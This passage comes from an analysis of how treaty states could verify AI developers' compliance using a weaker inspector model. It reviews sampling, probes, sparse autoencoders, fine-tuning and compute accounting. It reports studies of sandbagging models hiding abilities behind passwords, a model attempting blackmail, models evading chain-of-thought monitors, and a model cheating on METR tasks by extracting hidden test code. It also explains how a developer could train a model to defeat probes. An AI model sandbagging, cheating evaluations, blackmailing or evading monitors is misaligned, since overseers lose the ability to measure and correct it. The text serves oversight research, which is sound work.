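An inspector with a tenth of the sensitivity needs to read ten times as many records, which is often feasible for a machine. False alarms are harder to deal with. At 10% sensitivity, the inspector would flag about 25 of the 23,000 records, of which only two or three would be real violations. A developer with no violations would get about 23 flags.

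A and B therefore can't treat a single flag as proof. They need a more reliable way to examine the flagged records, such as running suspicious code on the test network, and 25 records would be few enough to check carefully. Without such a method, A could only compare the total number of flags with the number it would expect from an honest developer. Chance alone would move the total by about five either way, which would hide the two or three extra flags. The inspector would have to read about 900,000 records for the excess to reach three times the normal variation, and A would need to know the false-alarm rate almost exactly.

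The formula also assumes an almost unlimited supply of records. If B has only 10,000 records and ten are violations, an inspector with 10% sensitivity that reads every record has only a 65% chance of detecting at least one violation.

A more serious assumption is that the inspector's misses are independent. A sensitivity of 10% could mean that the inspector has a one-in-ten chance of catching each violation, or that it always recognises one disguise in ten and never recognises the other nine. The states' tests would give the same average in both cases. But if B uses a single disguise for all its violations, the second kind of inspector has only a 10% chance of catching B. Reading 23 million records instead of 23,000 doesn't improve that chance, because an inspector that doesn't recognise the disguise will miss it every time.

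The states should expect this correlation. One script may have produced all of B's hidden data, so every record would carry the same disguise. If B has rehearsed against an open-weight inspector, it can use a disguise that always works, reducing s to zero. The makers might even have caused the blind spot by removing the inspector's knowledge of hacking.

A and B can test for this before they rely on the formula. They could hide 100 violations in sample records, using ten disguises ten times each. If the inspector finds ten violations spread across most of the disguises, the formula's assumption roughly holds. If all ten share one disguise, reading more records will help only against a developer careless enough to use it. Like the attack trials during certification, this test covers only the disguises the states thought of.

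### More computing time

A and B could also let the inspector read each record more than once. If each reading gives it an independent 10% chance of noticing a violation, 22 readings give it a 90% chance, but they would also raise the false-alarm rate on each record from 0.1% to about 2.2%. The readings won't be fully independent, since the same model is likely to misunderstand the same passage in the same way.

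The experiments with weak judges give little evidence that thinking longer makes a judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found that three rounds of argument helped no more than one. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning before answering either made no difference or made it less accurate. Their judges date from before developers routinely trained models to reason at length, so newer ones may gain more from extra time. But Elasky and colleagues used much newer models and also found no benefit from extra rounds.

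Extra computing time helps more when the inspector can use it to run something. The inspector can make more attempts at the test network or repeat more segments of training, and each run produces a result it can mark or check.

### Splitting the task

An inspector that can't follow hidden data through twenty renamed and merged files may be able to answer a small question about each file, such as which other files went into it. An ordinary program can then join the answers into a chain that traces the data.

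The small questions also give the inspector more chances to make a mistake. If it answers each correctly 95% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of getting all twenty right. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that to 86%, if the mistakes are independent. B could respond by making the chain longer or one link much harder than the rest.

Splitting can also hide a violation that is visible only in the whole. One file might contain a list of common passwords, another a network scanner, and a third a program that sleeps until midnight, and each has an innocent use. Someone has to decide which pieces belong together, and that may be as hard as answering the original question. Splitting therefore works best when the states know what form a violation would take, such as forbidden data reaching a training run.

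Some evidence supports dividing the gap into smaller steps. When Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models to pass labels from a weak teacher to the strongest chess student, the student did better than when it learned directly from the weak teacher. The same method gave only small improvements on language tasks and none in predicting people's preferences.

### Several inspectors

A pool of inspectors is useful to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues extend an earlier measure of this, which compares how often two models are right or wrong together with how often that would happen by chance:

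similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two inspectors that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. But if they agree on 94% of cases, their similarity is 0.67, both are wrong 7% of the time, and the second inspector disagrees with fewer than a third of the first one's errors.

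When A and B choose a second inspector, they may therefore do better with a slightly less accurate model that makes different mistakes from the first than with the best one available. They should measure how similar the two models' mistakes are on concealed violations, because models that differ on general knowledge questions could still miss the same hidden code. Capable models are becoming more similar, which suggests that suitable second inspectors will become harder to find. A simple program that searches for one kind of violation may add more than another language model, because it is unlikely to misread text the way a language model does.

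### Making the inspected party explain itself

The agreement could require B to explain its records instead of leaving the inspector to work them out. B's engineers know what every script does, and B's model could write a clear account of each one without anything leaving the sealed machine. But the inspector might believe whatever it reads. When Kenton and colleagues let a strong model choose which answer to defend and argue for it alone, the weaker judge was about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. People have similar trouble. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the errors human judges made in earlier experiments arose because the lone advocate obscured the relevant evidence.

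*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes that the judge accept a claim only if it passes a set of checks, however persuasive the explanation is. Each check has a known maximum chance of passing a false claim. If that maximum is 50% and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten of them.

For A and B, this means demanding explanations that the inspector can check. "This script is for maintenance" would not be enough. B would have to say which public collection each training file came from, and the inspector would pick files at random and compare them with the originals. If 5% of B's statements were false, checking 50 at random would have a 92% chance of exposing at least one. Comparing a file with its original takes almost no ability, so the gap between the inspector and B's model hardly matters. But if B hid only a handful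 of files among millions, a random check would probably miss them.

Asking for explanations also moves some of the work to B, which knows the answers, and this is fair when B wants permission to deploy. But every developer has old files that nobody can account for. Treating each of them as a violation of the agreement would penalise honest developers with untidy records, while excusing them all would let B leave its hidden data unexplained. The states would have to decide how much unexplained material a developer may keep and whether it may train on any of it.

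## What access to weights and activations adds

Random checks can test B's claims about its records, but they can't show what B's finished model can do. To find that out, the inspector has to question the model or look inside it. Proposals for white-box inspection often rely on the substitution claim that an inspector with access to a model's internals needs less ability than one that can only question it.

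Consider a single question, such as whether B's model exceeds the hacking limit, with the sensitivity and false-alarm rate fixed at levels A and B will accept. Let *q* be the lowest ability at which an inspector with black-box access meets both targets, and *w* the lowest ability at which one with white-box access does. The weaker claim about white-box access is that *w* < *q*. The stronger claim is that *w* also stays the same as B's models improve, so an inspector that is good enough today remains good enough. The stronger claim matters more to A and B because their inspector falls further behind every month. If only the weaker claim is true, white-box access just postpones the point at which their inspector is no longer good enough.

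With access to the weights, an inspector can answer some questions equally well however capable the model is. For example, a short program can confirm that B has deployed the same model it submitted for inspection by comparing fingerprints of the two sets of weights. Hacking ability is much harder to assess, because nobody can yet read it directly from the weights.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued early on for letting auditors attack, interpret and fine-tune models from the inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, because it works on any kind of model and the outputs show how the system would behave in use. The paper doesn't settle when an auditor needs more access. An auditor needs more to check a capability limit, for example, because a model built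 to cheat may behave differently during the test.

### When answers carry no information

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested how well investigators could catch a sandbagging model. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), the research group FAR.AI, and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging.

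Two of the five models hid their abilities. Cedar, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, imitated one with eight billion unless its prompt contained a password. Oak, built from the same large model, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the prompt described the available tools with the usual four-space indentation rather than two. Two of the three honest models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that the first team had added to attract suspicion. The third was a copy of the small Llama model, padded with layers that did nothing to make it look larger.

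In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They mainly read transcripts and tried different prompts. They correctly suspected Oak, but also accused all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their sensitivity was 50% and their false-alarm rate was 100%, although five models are far too few to estimate either rate.

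Cedar was hard to catch because the first team had trained it to match the small model's probabilities for each possible next word, not just its most likely answers. If the imitation were perfect, an honest weak model and a sandbagging strong one would be equally likely to give any particular answer. An inspector that put the chance of sandbagging at 30% before the test would still have to put it at 30% after a million questions, however intelligent it was.

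Tests can also mislead when nobody has planted a password. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an invented scenario in which it read emails revealing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. When the researchers removed the parts of its activations that encoded ideas such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

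From the first result alone, an inspector could be 95% confident that the blackmail rate in this scenario was below about 1.7%. The second result, with parts of the activations removed, was 7%. Removing them may have disturbed the model in other ways, so 7% isn't an estimate of how it would behave in real use. The model also declined to blackmail anyone in most of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds. But the first result was clean partly because the model recognised the test.

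Many developers also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This requires less than white-box access but more access than an ordinary user may get. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes less incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and evade monitoring, the model could do so undetected. Just telling it that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to a system card passage quoted by Gizmodo.

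OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and found that it breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor. However, OpenAI warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported. If he is right, reading a model's activations isn't ready to replace reading its words, even though reading its words is becoming a worse method.

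### Probes

A probe is a simple rule that turns an activation into a score. The inspector gives the model two sets of inputs that differ in one respect and records the activations at one layer. It then finds a list of numbers *v* and a threshold *c* such that, for an activation *h*,

v · h > c

is usually true for the first set and false for the second. During the real test, the inspector computes the same score and looks for high values.

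To build probes, the investigators in the sandbagging game told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character and then gave it true or false statements. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores across many tasks, which made them arguably the best method of the first phase, but the investigators didn't trust them enough to act on the scores.

The investigators had some reason for doubt. The double negatives also produced high scores, and they couldn't separate this effect from real deception. The final-layer probe didn't work at all on Oak. Its score didn't rise when they asked Oak to underperform, so they ignored that probe. Maple, an honest model, looked suspicious because they had compared its scores with too few ordinary conversations. Taylor and colleagues later found that Maple no longer looked suspicious when compared with a larger, more varied set.

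To use a probe, the inspector has to know in advance what it is looking for and have labelled examples of it. It also needs to know what scores an honest model would get. The inspector needs intelligence to interpret a high score, though not to compute it. A probe can detect information that a model holds but doesn't use, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. A probe for hacking might therefore give a high score because B's model is processing text about hacking, whether or not the model can hack.

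The rules also barred the first team from training its models to defeat white-box detectors, though earlier research had shown this is possible. B's developer would have no such restriction, and if it had the certified inspector and its probe examples, it could train its model until the probe stopped responding. The inspector could make this harder by choosing new examples on the day of the inspection and fitting new probes inside the sealed machine.

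### Sparse autoencoders

An inspector that doesn't know what to look for can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into simpler parts. The network learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₙ, and rewrites an activation as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where almost all the amounts f₁ to fₙ are zero. Training rewards the network for reconstructing the activation accurately while using few directions. Researchers call these directions features, and a single feature may correspond to something recognisable, such as computer code or criticism of a government.

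The inspector can train the dictionary without a particular suspicion, but each model it inspects needs its own dictionary, and training one takes a lot of compute. Researchers can download ready-made dictionaries for well-known open-weight models. B's model is new and secret, so the inspector would have to train a dictionary during its week in the data centre or accept one from B, and B could leave out the features it wants to hide.

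Someone also has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly. This is harder for a weaker inspector. If a feature corresponds to an attack technique the inspector has never seen, the texts may appear to have nothing in common. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to discard positions in a text where the active features shared no recognisable theme, because these were probably noise. An inspector that did the same could discard the features it was least able to understand.

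Taylor and colleagues tried this method only after the game, when they already knew the answers. It produced some suspicious features, but they couldn't tell whether investigators using it during the game would have avoided false alarms.

### Turning activations into words

Gurnee and colleagues introduced a tool that needs less compute, the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would affect the model's tendency to output each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text. Averaging this effect over a thousand prompts gives one large table of numbers per layer. Multiplying an activation by its layer's table and then applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output. The calculation requires the weights because it traces effects through the network's layers.

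The lens can list words that never appear in the output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one. The lens listed "panic" when the model changed its plan, and "fake" before the model had written any word related to deception.

The researchers also examined a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in the automated graders used in its training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. The lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias" even for prompts unrelated to those biases. Neither word appeared in the top 25 for a version of the model without the hidden aim.

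Searching these lists for a fixed set of words takes almost no ability, but the inspector has to know which words to search for, as Gurnee and colleagues did. An inspector with no specific suspicion would have to read every list, and a 1,000-token text examined at 50 layers, with ten words per list, produces half a million words. The lens can also show only ideas that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and an action the model has practised thoroughly might bypass this part of the activations.

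An activation oracle gives fuller answers. It is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in sentences. The inspector could ask, "What is the model planning?" and get a reply it can read easily. However, the reply may have no basis in the activations, and an inspector too weak to interpret them itself has few ways to check. A and B would also have to certify the oracle, then train it to read the activations of each new model.

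### Comparing checkpoints

An inspector may not know what normal activations look like in a model more capable than itself. An earlier checkpoint of the same model can provide a baseline. The inspector gives both versions the same inputs and looks for differences in their activations.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to four checkpoints of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. They gave each one 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "trick", "secretly" and "fraud" in the lens's lists. The first checkpoint produced almost none. The second, which had read documents about cheating but had not practised it, produced many. The count rose further after training on coding tasks and fell only partly after safety training. On requests unrelated to coding, the lens found nothing in any checkpoint, so an inspector that asked only about other subjects would have missed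 the problem.

Comparison can also work without a fixed list of words. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which a language model compared activations from before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than prompt-based methods did.

With this method, the inspector needs to know less about B's model but must be sure that the earlier checkpoint is clean. If B added the forbidden skill before the first checkpoint it handed over, both versions contain it and comparing them won't reveal it. The inspector needs training logs and code to establish where a checkpoint came from. The two checkpoints should also be close together, since months of ordinary training would produce thousands of harmless differences.

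### Fine-tuning to bring out an ability

In the second phase of the sandbagging game, the investigators could train the models for the first time. They took one example of Claude Opus, a stronger model, solving a task that the suspect model did poorly on. They trained the suspect model repeatedly on that example, tested it on the rest of the tasks, and kept the version that improved the most.

Cedar's scores rose sharply, past the level it reached with its password, and the investigators raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But they had no time to train on a hacking exercise, and their estimate for Oak fell from 93% to 49%. Overall, they classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one hacking example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it.

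The choice of training examples matters more than the amount of training. Training Cedar on one kind of task also improved it on most others, because it underperformed on almost everything. Training on a different task doesn't work for a model that hides only one skill. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't help either. The inspector therefore has to know which skill B might be hiding, but the agreement already names that skill.

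It also needs a correct example, which a weaker inspector may be unable to write. But the inspector doesn't have to solve the hardest tasks itself, because one solved task brought out Cedar's performance on a whole set. A and B could have human experts write a few examples in advance. The inspector could also collect any rare successes by B's model on the test network and train on those, but this wouldn't work if the model never succeeds.

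Honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the investigators still suspected it. Part of such a gain can be luck, because the inspector keeps the best-scoring version. If a model's true score is 50% and the inspector tests ten versions on 100 questions each, the best will score about 58% on average, assuming the chance variations are independent. The inspector can correct for this by retesting the chosen version on new questions.

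Some of these false alarms don't matter to A and B, because their agreement limits what a model can do. If training on one example lets B's model break into the network, the model may be over the limit whether or not it was sandbagging. But training can also teach a skill instead of revealing it. Most models became nearly unbeatable at noughts and crosses after one example, because the opponent always played the same moves and the models could copy the winning game. Even Oak's 35-point gain from training was much larger than the 13 points it gained from its password.

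The states would therefore have to decide how much training a fair test allows. The game's rules allowed up to sixteen examples. A and B could set a similar maximum, test on networks that differ from the one in the example, and give the same training to a model they know to be honest. If that model gains 3 points and B's model gains 40, the training alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

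### How investigators performed on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues studied a broader question than the sandbagging game did, and used many more models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, flattery, and inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gave them 56 models.

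The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It attempted each combination of model and tool 16 times. It made ten guesses after each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | Has the model continue plain text instead of answering as an assistant | 58.0% |
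| User sampling with a helper | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | The investigator writes its own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Provides transcripts from a separate auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

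The helper is another model that writes many varied inputs and returns all the results. The three best tools needed no access to activations. Honesty steering was the only listed tool that did, and the investigator performed worse with it than with no tool.

The other white-box tools did better in some cases. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the simpler training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. Activation oracles and one form of steering were the most useful, and each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

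In the sandbagging game, by contrast, black-box methods failed and fine-tuning worked. Much of the difference comes from what was planted in the models. A flattering model flatters people in ordinary conversation, and a varied set of prompts will eventually bring out most of the other planted behaviours. But a skill locked behind a password appears only when someone supplies the password or changes the model. White-box access is therefore more valuable for finding hidden abilities than for finding behaviours that the model sometimes shows.

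### When the right evidence doesn't help

More access often made the inspector worse, even though in theory it could have ignored the extra information. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the inspector reach the right answer. They give three reasons for the gap.

The investigator often failed to use a good tool. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Text completion with a helper reliably exposed some behaviours that were found in only about 15% of runs without a helper. When the investigator could supply the first words of an answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

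Misleading evidence also distracted the investigator. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with no extra tool. In half of these runs, it used its remaining questions to test ideas from the summaries.

The third problem was interpreting the evidence. One model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder revealed a directly relevant feature, which represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the investigator followed up with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

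A program can fix the first problem by running every tool in a set order, which is roughly what the helper did. A and B could agree on that order during certification. The other two problems require judgement. Tools sometimes led the investigator to the right idea. With ordinary chat, the investigator found one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It found the hostility in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders and 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 each with text completion and prefilling with a helper.

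People have done better on a similar task. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in an auditing game Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four human teams identified the aim of a model that exploited its graders' biases. Four teams and one model are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill.

### Whether the tools carry over to stronger models

None of these studies directly tests the substitution claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 is newer than Llama 3.3 70B and almost certainly more capable, so AuditBench measures a stronger model inspecting a weaker one. AuditBench also varies the tools but not the investigator. To test the claim, researchers would need to give investigators of increasing ability both kinds of access to the same model and see whether the weaker investigators gained more from access to weights and activations. They would then need to repeat the experiment on a stronger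 model to see whether the ability an investigator needs stayed the same.

AuditBench can't provide a false-alarm rate either, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. Allowing ten guesses is also lenient, because an inspector that gave A ten possible violations, nine of them wrong, would probably cause a dispute every time.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. The researchers added each one by briefly fine-tuning a finished model, using a method that limited the change to 64 directions, out of thousands, in each weight matrix it altered. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such fine-tuning leaves small, readable traces. If B built hacking ability into its model throughout training, there might be no compact trace to find.

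Small changes in how the researchers prepared the models had a large effect on the tools' success. Average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, even though all the models started as Llama 3.3 70B and had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. If results vary this much between versions of one model, A and B can't assume the results will hold for a new model with a different design.

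The fine-tuning results have a similar weakness. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and only one team of investigators tested them. B could also train its model in advance until examples like the inspector's no longer brought out the skill.

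Gurnee and colleagues' work offers more hope for inspecting stronger models, because several of their cases involve commercially released Anthropic models in which nothing had been deliberately planted. But people chose the examples and interpreted the words, and they worked for the developer, with full knowledge of how it had trained the models. A shared inspector would have a week to examine a model that B may have prepared for the inspection.

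### Questions that access makes easier

A weaker inspector gains the most from access when the question is narrow and something other than its own judgement can confirm the answer. Comparing fingerprints is the clearest case. Another is checking whether B has padded a small model to make it look large. The investigators in the sandbagging game suspected the padded model because it performed worse than they expected for its size. A program that compared each layer's input with its output could have shown that the extra layers did nothing.

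Access to weights also helps the inspector test for the hidden hacking skill, because it can fine-tune a copy of B's model on a few agreed examples and use a test network that records any break-ins. The ability this requires may rise slowly as B's models improve, since people can supply the examples and the network records the results. If the fine-tuned model fails to break in, it might still be able to hack, because B may have found a way to make it resist the training. But the inspector would have ruled out the simple password lock that defeats black-box testing, and this is probably the strongest case for giving a weaker inspector the weights.

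Access also helps the inspector somewhat in deciding whether to trust a test. Probes or the Jacobian lens could show that B's model recognised the test network as artificial, and the inspector could then design a more realistic test. Neither method is reliable enough to justify an accusation, but a request for another test burdens B much less than a verdict of "over the limit".

Broad questions, such as whether B's model has any hidden behaviour, remain difficult. To answer them, the inspector has to think of the right explanation, recognise it in unfamiliar activations and reject misleading alternatives, all of which depend on its own ability. More access could even make a weak inspector less accurate, because it would have more data to misinterpret.

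A should therefore insist on the right to fine-tune B's model, not just to read its activations. B has less reason to refuse this to an AI inspector that the states wipe afterwards than to human auditors. The inspector should also run the model itself, because B could otherwise supply activations from a different model.

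## Estimating capabilities from training records

Fine-tuning and probes both depend on how B's model behaves during an inspection, and B may have prepared the model for it. The training record gives the inspector another way to estimate the model's ability. A sandbagging model can fail a test on purpose, but it can't change how much text it trained on or how long B's chips ran. If a known rule linked these quantities to ability, even a weak inspector could calculate the model's ability from them.

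Direct tests stop being useful once models can do the hardest tasks in them, which gives A and B another reason to look at training records.

### A test without enough hard tasks

METR tests a model on software tasks and calculates its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The test has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

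In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated.

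| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks, but the longest tasks take a day, so that estimate comes from extending a curve far beyond the data. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval in the second row reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

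A more capable inspector with the same tasks and results would still have the same three estimates. It would need longer tasks and a rule for scoring cheating. A and B might choose a different rule from METR's, because a model that breaks into the scoring software shows some of the hacking ability their agreement limits.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It had used a similar argument for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had a usable measurement for that model, about 2 hours 42 minutes, but it also relied on finding no "risk-critical changes" to the model's architecture or training incentives.

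Evaluators already judge a model partly by how its developer made it. But arguing from the trend works only if the new model follows it, and A most needs the inspector to catch a model that doesn't. METR also had a cooperative developer, while A has to assume that B may hand over a false record.

### Establishing that the record is genuine

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof of training data", a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. One of its checks relies on temporary overfitting. A model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and the effect fades as training continues. If B claims it trained on a certain batch of text between two checkpoints, the inspector can measure how much better the later checkpoint predicts that batch, then use an ordinary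 program to compare this with the improvement on similar text.

Another check requires B to commit to a random seed before training starts. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If B could choose the seed afterwards, it could search for one that made a false account of the training fit the finished model. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, their checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on earlier methods of proving that training took place, but B's engineers would look for new ones.

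The overfitting check works only on data that B lists, because the inspector can't test a passage it doesn't have. To find omissions, the inspector has to repeat a segment of training and check whether the listed data alone lead to the next checkpoint. Rounding differences between computers can slightly change the result of an honest repetition, which lets B hide small changes. To prevent this, Cankaya would have B record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and how many examples it processed at once. With this information, the inspector could reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, even on different hardware.

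Repeating segments of a frontier run also requires a large, secure computer. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that current confidential computing is typically unsuited to training or running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The states would probably need physically guarded machines.

Even if a record is genuine, B may have left out a whole training run. Fingerprints of the data centre's network traffic can help with this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device to record them. The device makes it hard for B to get the results of secret training out of the building unnoticed, though it doesn't directly stop the training itself.

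Another safeguard is what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. B lists what its chips did, and the inspector checks that too few chip-hours remain for a hidden run. Suppose B has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and says that it used 40% of their capacity for 72 days, or about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If B actually achieved 50%, it could have done another 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a hidden run a quarter the size of the declared one. Baker and colleagues say that estimating the best achievable efficiency of a given workload still needs research.

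### From operations to abilities

Once the inspector trusts the record, counting the operations takes one line:

operations ≈ 6 × N × T

Here N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

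This formula is for a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should be the number used. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, the full count would overstate its training compute twentyfold.

The next step is to predict the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Loss falls fairly smoothly as models and datasets grow, and a formula that describes this is called a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a well-known one in 2022:

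loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / T^0.28

The first number is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. For the example above, the formula gives a loss of about 1.81. With ten times as many operations, divided evenly between a larger model and more data, it gives 1.78. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to much smaller models, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show that the curve becomes so flat that a 2% error in the predicted loss could correspond to a tenfold error in the size of the run.

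The inspector can avoid this error by measuring the loss instead of predicting it. It can run each checkpoint on ordinary text and compare the measured loss with B's training log. If B trained the model to underperform only at the end of training, an earlier checkpoint may still show how capable the model was.

Loss on ordinary text is a weak indicator of hacking ability, however. Suppose B replaces 10 billion of the 16.7 trillion tokens with hacking exercises, which is a great deal of practice. The number of operations stays the same, and the average loss on ordinary text would probably barely change, because the exercises make up only 0.06% of the data.

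In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto developed an approach they called observational scaling laws. They compared benchmark results from about 100 public models and found that a few underlying abilities explained most of the differences. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned training compute into those abilities. Ruan and colleagues could use results on simpler benchmarks to predict how stronger models would perform on more complex tasks.

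A and B could do the same with models whose hacking ability they have already established. They would fit a curve relating general ability to success on the test network, then place B's new model on it. They would not need to predict the loss, but they would need to know how efficiently B's latest methods turn compute into ability. If they estimate this efficiency from B's earlier models, B could have made those models sandbag too.

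A fairly accurate forecast can also fail to settle whether B has kept to the agreement. Suppose the model's forecast chance of breaking into the test network is 0.3% per attempt, and past forecasts have been wrong by up to a factor of three either way. The real chance could then be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9%. Over a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success would be between 10% and 60%, a range that includes the agreed limit of 50%.

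*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that new abilities can emerge unexpectedly as models grow and that the relationship between training compute and performance is unpredictable. It concludes that verification should monitor computations as they happen and ideally prevent violations. Real-time monitoring would stop B from exceeding an agreed number of operations, but the states would still have to choose the limit. As Baker and colleagues point out, confirming that a model used fewer than X operations doesn't show that the limit addresses the danger.

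### A year of better methods

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. The table shows how many operations older methods would need to match a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, depending on how quickly efficiency rises. The last column uses a gap of 16 months, the inspector's lag on its first day of service.

| Yearly rise in efficiency | Equivalent run with methods a year older | Equivalent run with methods 16 months older |
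|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | about 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 6-fold | 3 × 10²⁶ | about 5.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 60-fold | 3 × 10²⁷ | about 1.2 × 10²⁸ |

The first two rates come from researchers at Epoch AI, who based the lower one on how well models predict text and the higher one on benchmark results. The 60-fold rate is Aaron Scher's estimate of catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed falls for reaching a level that another model has already reached. Developers that are catching up can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's outputs, so this rate shouldn't be applied to the frontier.

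A and B may therefore need different rates. The lower rates may suit A's best models, which are reaching capabilities no earlier model had. B is behind, so the catch-up rate may suit its models better. If the agreement limited every developer to 10²⁶ operations, B's run would be well within the limit. Yet the resulting model could be as capable as one trained a year earlier with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, thirty times the limit.

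The inspector's age matters less here than when it judges a script, because A and B can update the formula's efficiency rate without changing the inspector's weights. But they can calculate a new rate only from models whose records and abilities they know. If A has an unpublished method that triples efficiency, B's experts won't have allowed for it, and the shared formula will underestimate A's models.

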